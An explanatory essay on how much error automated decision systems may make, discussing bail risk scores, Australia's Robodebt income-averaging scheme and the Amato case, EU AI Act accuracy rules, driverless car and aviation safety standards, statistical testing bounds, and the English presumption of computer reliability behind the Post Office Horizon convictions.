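Someone in group A who would never reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. A similar disparity occurred in Broward County, where ProPublica's figures imply base rates of about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

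A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To lower group A's rate to 29% at the same PPV, the score could flag only 217 of the group's 500 reoffenders, 108 fewer than before. With better information about group A, it could still flag 325 and cut false flags to 144. A flag would then be right 69% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so judges would have a reason to treat the same flag more severely when the defendant came from group A. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the score never flags anyone falsely, which no real score achieves.

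Choosing among these errors is a moral decision. A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would stay out of trouble cares more about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and a future victim cares more about the reoffenders the score misses. If the court doesn't decide how much each concern matters, the company that designs the score will decide by default.

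Court records can't establish the true base rates of crime, because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police watch one neighborhood more closely than another, its residents will have a higher measured base rate even if people in both behave the same way. Some flags may then look correct only because police were watching the flagged person's neighborhood more closely.

### Algorithms against judges

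A court deciding whether to use an algorithm's score needs to know how the algorithm compares with a judge, but bail records make that hard to determine. If a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what he would have done outside jail.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly worked around the lack of outcomes for jailed defendants. They used New York City cases, which are assigned to stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail as well, until as many people were jailed as under a stricter judge. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the records showed the outcome.

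"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear in court, which New York law told judges to consider. A judge who was also considering violence, or a defendant's children, might have had good reasons for some of the apparent mistakes, though the algorithm's choices also reduced violent crime in the simulation.

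Those gains assume that judges follow the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Letting judges overrule an algorithm can therefore improve decisions, but perhaps only for a few judges, and a court would have to measure each judge's performance to identify them.

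A different score did badly in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw it. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. An algorithm built for research can outperform judges on New York's records, but that doesn't show that the score another county uses will do the same.

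The effect of a score on a single case is even harder to know. COMPAS classed a Wisconsin defendant named Loomis as high-risk, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), he appealed, arguing that nobody could examine the program's secret workings. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score, though it urged caution in using such programs. If the court was right, the score neither harmed Loomis nor helped the judge. A judge's written reasons can't confirm this, because they don't show what the sentence would have been without the score.

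### How a yearly average became a debt

Robodebt involved much simpler arithmetic. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the government used Robodebt to try to find people who had reported too little. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported, invited them to prove otherwise and demanded the money if they didn't.

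Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports all of this truthfully. Her average over the year is $500 a fortnight, so the system counts $500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. Its figure is wrong for all 26 fortnights of the year, even though the yearly total is right. These errors don't cancel out, because people tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, and averaging adds income to those fortnights.

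Such cases were normal. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, writes in The Conversation that only between under 3% and 10% of recipients had stable income over a year, depending on the type of payment. For most of the rest, income varied by more than $200 a fortnight. Officials had averaged incomes before Robodebt, but according to LSJ, a law journal, they did so relatively rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. A recipient who knows her wages were steady can confirm that the average is about right.

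### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Deanna Amato worked at a café in Melbourne and began studying full-time in February 2012. From April to June she received Austudy, a payment for older students. More than five years later the department checked her income against her tax records. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), which both sides in her court case accepted, gives the calculation.

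| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income in the tax year, from tax records | $24,811.00 |
| Average per day, over 366 days | $67.79 |
| Assumed income per fortnight | $949.05 |
| Austudy that she had received | $2,882.20 |
| Overpayment that the department alleged | $2,924.28 |
| Penalty added | $291.10 |
| Actual overpayment, in one fortnight | $1.48 |

The alleged overpayment was more than the department had paid Amato in total. An officer had assumed that her payments began two weeks earlier than they did. When she eventually phoned, another officer corrected the dates and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but still relied on the average.

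She hadn't replied to the letters because they went to an address she had left in 2014. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to tell the department that she had moved. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund, $1,709.87, and she learned of the debt from her accountant four months later. After she sued, the department asked her employer and her bank what she had really earned. It found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another. It had also failed to pay her $482.83 for the two weeks before her payments began, so on balance it owed her $485.16.

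### Silence as proof

A compliance officer, not the computer, made the final decision about Amato's debt. The officer checked her file, phoned her twice, left messages and, within an hour of the second call, decided that she owed the money. But officers were instructed that if someone didn't explain the discrepancy, they had to treat the averaged figure as "sufficiently accurate" to conclude that there was a debt. They also could not use the income she had reported at the time unless somebody had verified it, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), the argument her lawyers filed. The average needed no verification. The officer's involvement did little to protect her, because the rules kept the best evidence out of the decision.

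Her lawyers argued that the scheme unlawfully reversed the burden of proof by requiring her to show that she owed nothing, when the law required the government to show that she owed a debt. A legal presumption that computers work properly can put people in a similar position in court. An unanswered letter is at least as much evidence that someone has moved, or is ill or frightened, as it is evidence of hidden wages. Even people who did reply often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years before, so a truthful person could end up with a debt because their records were poor.

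The penalty depended on the further inference that the person had broken a duty to give information. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reprints, the Royal Commission described a belief within the department that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption".

In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. The judge's orders, quoted in The Canberra Times, state that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight.

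### What the inquiries found

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion under the scheme from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected in about 29 decisions the use of averaging as a basis for a debt. The government neither followed nor appealed these decisions, and the scheme ran for more than two more years. Some people told the court that they had thought of suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he didn't owe.

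Although the debts were unlawful, some of the 433,000 people had probably received too much, and a proper check might have established how much. Because the government cancelled the averaged debts, nobody has a reliable error rate for Robodebt. The cases show that the method had no legal basis and could go badly wrong, but someone like Amato, who found a lawyer and won, isn't representative of everyone who received a letter.

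Legal cases also depend on which documents are disclosed. In 2021 the judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel witnesses to testify, reported in 2023 that averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission also found that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet left out both the averaging and official advice that it was unlawful.

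In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog that cleared the scheme in 2017. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because too little of its evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial, and almost all the penalties so far have been paid with public money.

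A first settlement in 2021 paid $112 million. In June 2026 a court approved another $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $2.4 billion, including about $1 billion in uncollected debts that the government cancelled. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules most payments for October 2026 to March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

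### When officials are too certain

In Robodebt, Australian officials did almost the reverse of demanding certainty. They accepted a crude estimate as though it could hardly be wrong, and left the people accused of owing money to find the mistakes. Unlike the man with asthma, who could have ignored ChatGPT Health's advice, Amato couldn't ignore a decision to take her refund.

The average had some value. If someone's tax records show $25,000 for a year in which they reported earning nothing, it is sensible to ask why. Under the threshold rule for weighing mistakes, the same figure can justify one action and not another. Asking an employer about someone's wages does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a modest probability is enough. Taking a poor person's tax refund does far more harm if they owe nothing. If that mistake is nine times as bad as failing to recover a real debt, the department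 should take the refund only when it is more than 90% sure that the person owes the money.

The department could have found out quickly. When it wrote to Amato's employer and bank on 9 July 2019, her employer answered within a week and her bank within two weeks.

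## Laws and standards: how much error is permitted and how it is shown

The debts raised under Robodebt were unlawful because averaged income could not prove that anyone owed money. The court did not have to decide what rate of wrong debts would have been acceptable. Laws on machines that make moral decisions mostly don't specify an acceptable error rate either. They require "appropriate" accuracy, or a machine at least as good as a certain kind of person, and leave others to decide what that means.

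A law is some evidence of what a society will tolerate, since elected politicians voted for it and companies have to follow it. But legislators may choose a vague word because they couldn't agree on a precise one, and few citizens read the text.

### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and criminal justice, and AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it for as long as it is in use, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to an explanatory note on the Commission's *Recital 74* page. The requirement should therefore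 rise as technology improves. But if every triage program on the market missed a quarter of heart attacks, a developer might argue that this was the state of the art.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most cases the developer decides what level of accuracy is appropriate, assesses its own system and documents its reasons. Independent bodies must check some systems before sale, and national authorities can object afterwards. European standards organisations are writing a technical standard on accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure, such as how to choose and report a measure, rather than set a limit on errors.

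None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

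Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage companies from thoroughly redesigning poor systems, because a redesigned system would have to meet the new requirements, while an unchanged one can still be sold to private customers.

### What the developer still has to choose

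Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of an app that looks for melanoma. Its developer first has to choose a measure. A popular one, the F1 score, combines sensitivity (S) with positive predictive value (P):

F1 = 2 × S × P / (S + P)

Suppose two apps examine the same group of patients, who have 100 melanomas between them.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 90% |
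| Melanomas missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 60 | 7 |
| F1 score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The scores are identical, but App B misses four times as many cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour reporting the measures separately. The developer still has to judge how many needless appointments to accept to find one more cancer. Some philosophers deny that anyone can weigh a death against a health service's efficiency.

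The choice of test patients can also hide errors. Suppose an app catches 950 of 1,000 melanomas, but only 10 of the 20 in women with dark skin. Its sensitivity is 95% overall but 50% for these women. A developer who checks the results by sex and by skin colour separately could easily miss this, because the app may still do well on average for women and for people with dark skin. Checking every combination of sex, skin colour and age requires a very large set of cases, so the developer has to decide which groups matter most.

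The right benchmark also depends on how the app is used. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should presumably do better than the dermatologist. One that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer could be less accurate and still be useful. The Act doesn't specify whether a human benchmark would be the average dermatologist or the best one.

The AI Act requires developers to document accuracy for "specific persons or groups". In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) interpret "persons" to include individuals. Suppose a bank trains ten models, each right about 90% of the time, and nine of them would give Maria a loan. If the bank happens to use the tenth, she is refused because of chance differences in training. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers train several comparable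 models, look for people like Maria on whom the models disagree, and tell the system's users, who can then have a person review those cases.

This is a practical safeguard, but the legal argument for it is less certain. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss the same phrase mainly as a rule about bias between groups. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence that they are right, since models trained on the same biased records may all make the same mistake.

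### Careful drivers and average drivers

Rules for driverless cars are more specific about the human benchmark. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer than they would be without the cars.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, held that the state should license driverless systems only if they promise less harm than human driving. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also considered automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than people do. The commission had no power to make law, but Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that its report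 paved the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

A car can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else causes 60% of crashes over 90% of the miles, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A car with 20% fewer crashes than average would do less harm than human drivers as a whole but be more dangerous than a careful driver. It would pass the German test and fail the British one, although in Kalra and Groves's model, keeping such cars off the roads usually leads to more deaths.

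The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, sets out draft principles. The department says it is unrealistic to expect no collisions, in effect rejecting the demand for certainty. It also decided against a numerical target. Britain has no large driverless fleet, so a developer could not collect enough crash data to show it had met one, and police records are unreliable in some areas.

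The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One is that the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, such as pedestrians.

Examiners can test how a car drives before it goes on sale, but a good test result is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Someone who passes a driving test can almost certainly recognise a child in a Halloween costume, so the examiner needn't check, but a program that drove just as well might not recognise the child. The department plans to monitor the cars' safety every year after authorisation, which should reveal some such failures, though only after they have happened.

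The public seems to accept the standard without much enthusiasm. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it. Participants in six workshops that the department commissioned gave it moderate support, and more once they understood that careful and competent drivers are better than average. They also found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

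The technology trade association techUK welcomed the British standard in October 2026 and supported the decision not to set numerical targets, which its members would have had to meet. Parliament must still approve the final principles. A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same phrase and could take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. An aircraft flying nonstop would take about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

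Regulators originally derived the one-in-a-billion figure from experience. Roughly one flight hour in a million ended in a serious accident, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million flight hours. Regulators divided that rate among about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each. The figure therefore describes one kind of equipment failure, not the chance that a flight ends in disaster, and it leaves out pilots' misjudgements.

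This makes it a poor model for triage. A program that mistakes a heart attack for a pulled muscle may be working as designed but lack enough information from the caller. Engineering could not reduce that kind of mistake to one in a billion. The target would also be extreme for driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, Americans have about one road death for every three million hours of driving, so a limit of one per billion hours would be more than 300 times as strict.

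Aircraft makers use backups instead of testing for a billion hours. If three independent channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But three copies of the same neural network are not independent, because a picture that fools one will probably fool them all. Makers also trace each part of the software back to a written requirement, which nobody can do with a network's learned connections. Mathematicians can prove properties of small networks, but the exact methods soon become impractical as networks grow.

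Levy and Perl (2026) present aviation as a model in *Bounding the Black Box*, and write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. Their source dates from 2011, before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Defenders of the standard can say that the software did what its specification required, but then the specification was wrong, and checking the software against it could not have made the aircraft safe.

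### What a clean record proves

The rule of thumb that a perfect score on n cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If a machine fails in a share d of cases, independently each time, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − d)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below d, n has to be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

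(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − d) ≈ 3/d

The approximation works for small d because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − d) is about −d. For a limit of 1%, the exact formula gives 299 cases.

The Swedish physicians wanted a triage program to miss no more than five emergencies in 100. A program could show this by catching 59 emergencies in a row, which would take about 420 calls at the Dutch clinics' rate of emergencies. But a program that misses 2% of emergencies has a 30% chance of catching all 59. A longer trial that allows a few misses would give good programs a better chance of passing.

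Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so d was 0.0000000109 per mile and 3/d was about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This would show only that the cars were no deadlier than the average driver.

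The formula assumes no deaths at all. Each death during the test adds to the distance required.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Safe cars will often need the longer distances. A car twice as safe as human drivers would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. Waymo's taxis have had three fatal crashes in almost that distance, which would put them in the last row.

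Software updates cause a bigger problem. Koopman recommends restarting the mile count after each major update, so a company that released one every month would have to drive 275 million miles a month.

The conditions in use have to match those in the test too. Suppose a car's braking system fails once in 10,000 stops on dry roads and once in 100 in snow. Testing on dry roads in Arizona would measure only the first rate. In a city where a tenth of stops are on snow, the overall rate would be about 11 in 10,000. The trials must also be independent, so 299 photographs of the same ten patients are much weaker evidence than photographs of 299 patients.

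### Letting the public set the rate

Levy and Perl complain that no major AI law or framework states an acceptable failure rate or a way to check one. They propose that, after a public debate, a public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which it applies. The developer would then test the system against that rate, and test it again after any major update or change of use. They compare setting the rate to setting a speed limit, where society also accepts some deaths in return for mobility. Engineers can't derive the acceptable rate from data, and Levy and Perl don't think developers should choose it.

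Their proposal would at least bring the moral decision into the open and prevent a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. But asking the public for a number would run into the same problems as the surveys, and people in the British workshops preferred to talk about how a careful driver behaves. A debate would probably work better if it asked people to choose between real options.

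A single failure rate is also too simple for most moral decisions, which need separate limits for false positives and false negatives. A majority might vote for a low overall rate that leaves most of the errors with a minority. As with Blackstone's ratio, agreeing on a number leaves open important questions about who suffers the errors.

A more basic weakness of the testing method is that it starts from cases a network already gets right. It adds small random changes to them, such as glare on a camera lens, and estimates how often these make the answer wrong. This could reveal that a braking system fails to detect a pedestrian in bright sunlight, but not that a triage program consistently tells people with severe asthma to wait. Levy and Perl accept that their method doesn't cover fairness or unfamiliar situations, and that its statistical assumptions often fail for language models when the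 input contains typing errors.

The method is illustrated with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one in a billion. Its statistical bound would require about 2.3 billion billion test cases to show with 99% confidence that the system meets that limit, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million cases a second. The method could still be useful for a limit of one in 1,000, for which the same bound would require about 2.3 million cases.

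### When courts presume that the computer was right

Until 2000, prosecutors in English criminal courts who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, called it burdensome and reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or due to wrong data. For years afterwards, courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

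From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls.

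A defendant could challenge the presumption, but the records that might have revealed a bug belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, disputed Horizon's figures at her trial in 2010, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of its data. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others. It held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and leaving the defendant to explain it. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions in 2024.

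The presumption was one cause of these convictions because it made it easier to treat silence about bugs as proof that there were none. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults, and many defendants pleaded guilty to avoid a worse sentence.

It also confuses a computer's general reliability with its reliability in the cases that reach court. Suppose branches produce 100,000 monthly accounts, of which 20 show shortfalls from real thefts and ten show false shortfalls caused by a bug. Then 99.99% of the accounts are correct, but a third of the people incriminated by them are innocent.

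The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. To avoid making every trial harder, the ministry suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and photographs, from any change. Requiring proof that a system has no bugs would exclude almost every computer record. A more workable rule would require prosecutors to disclose the system's known faults and show that none of them is likely to explain the missing money.
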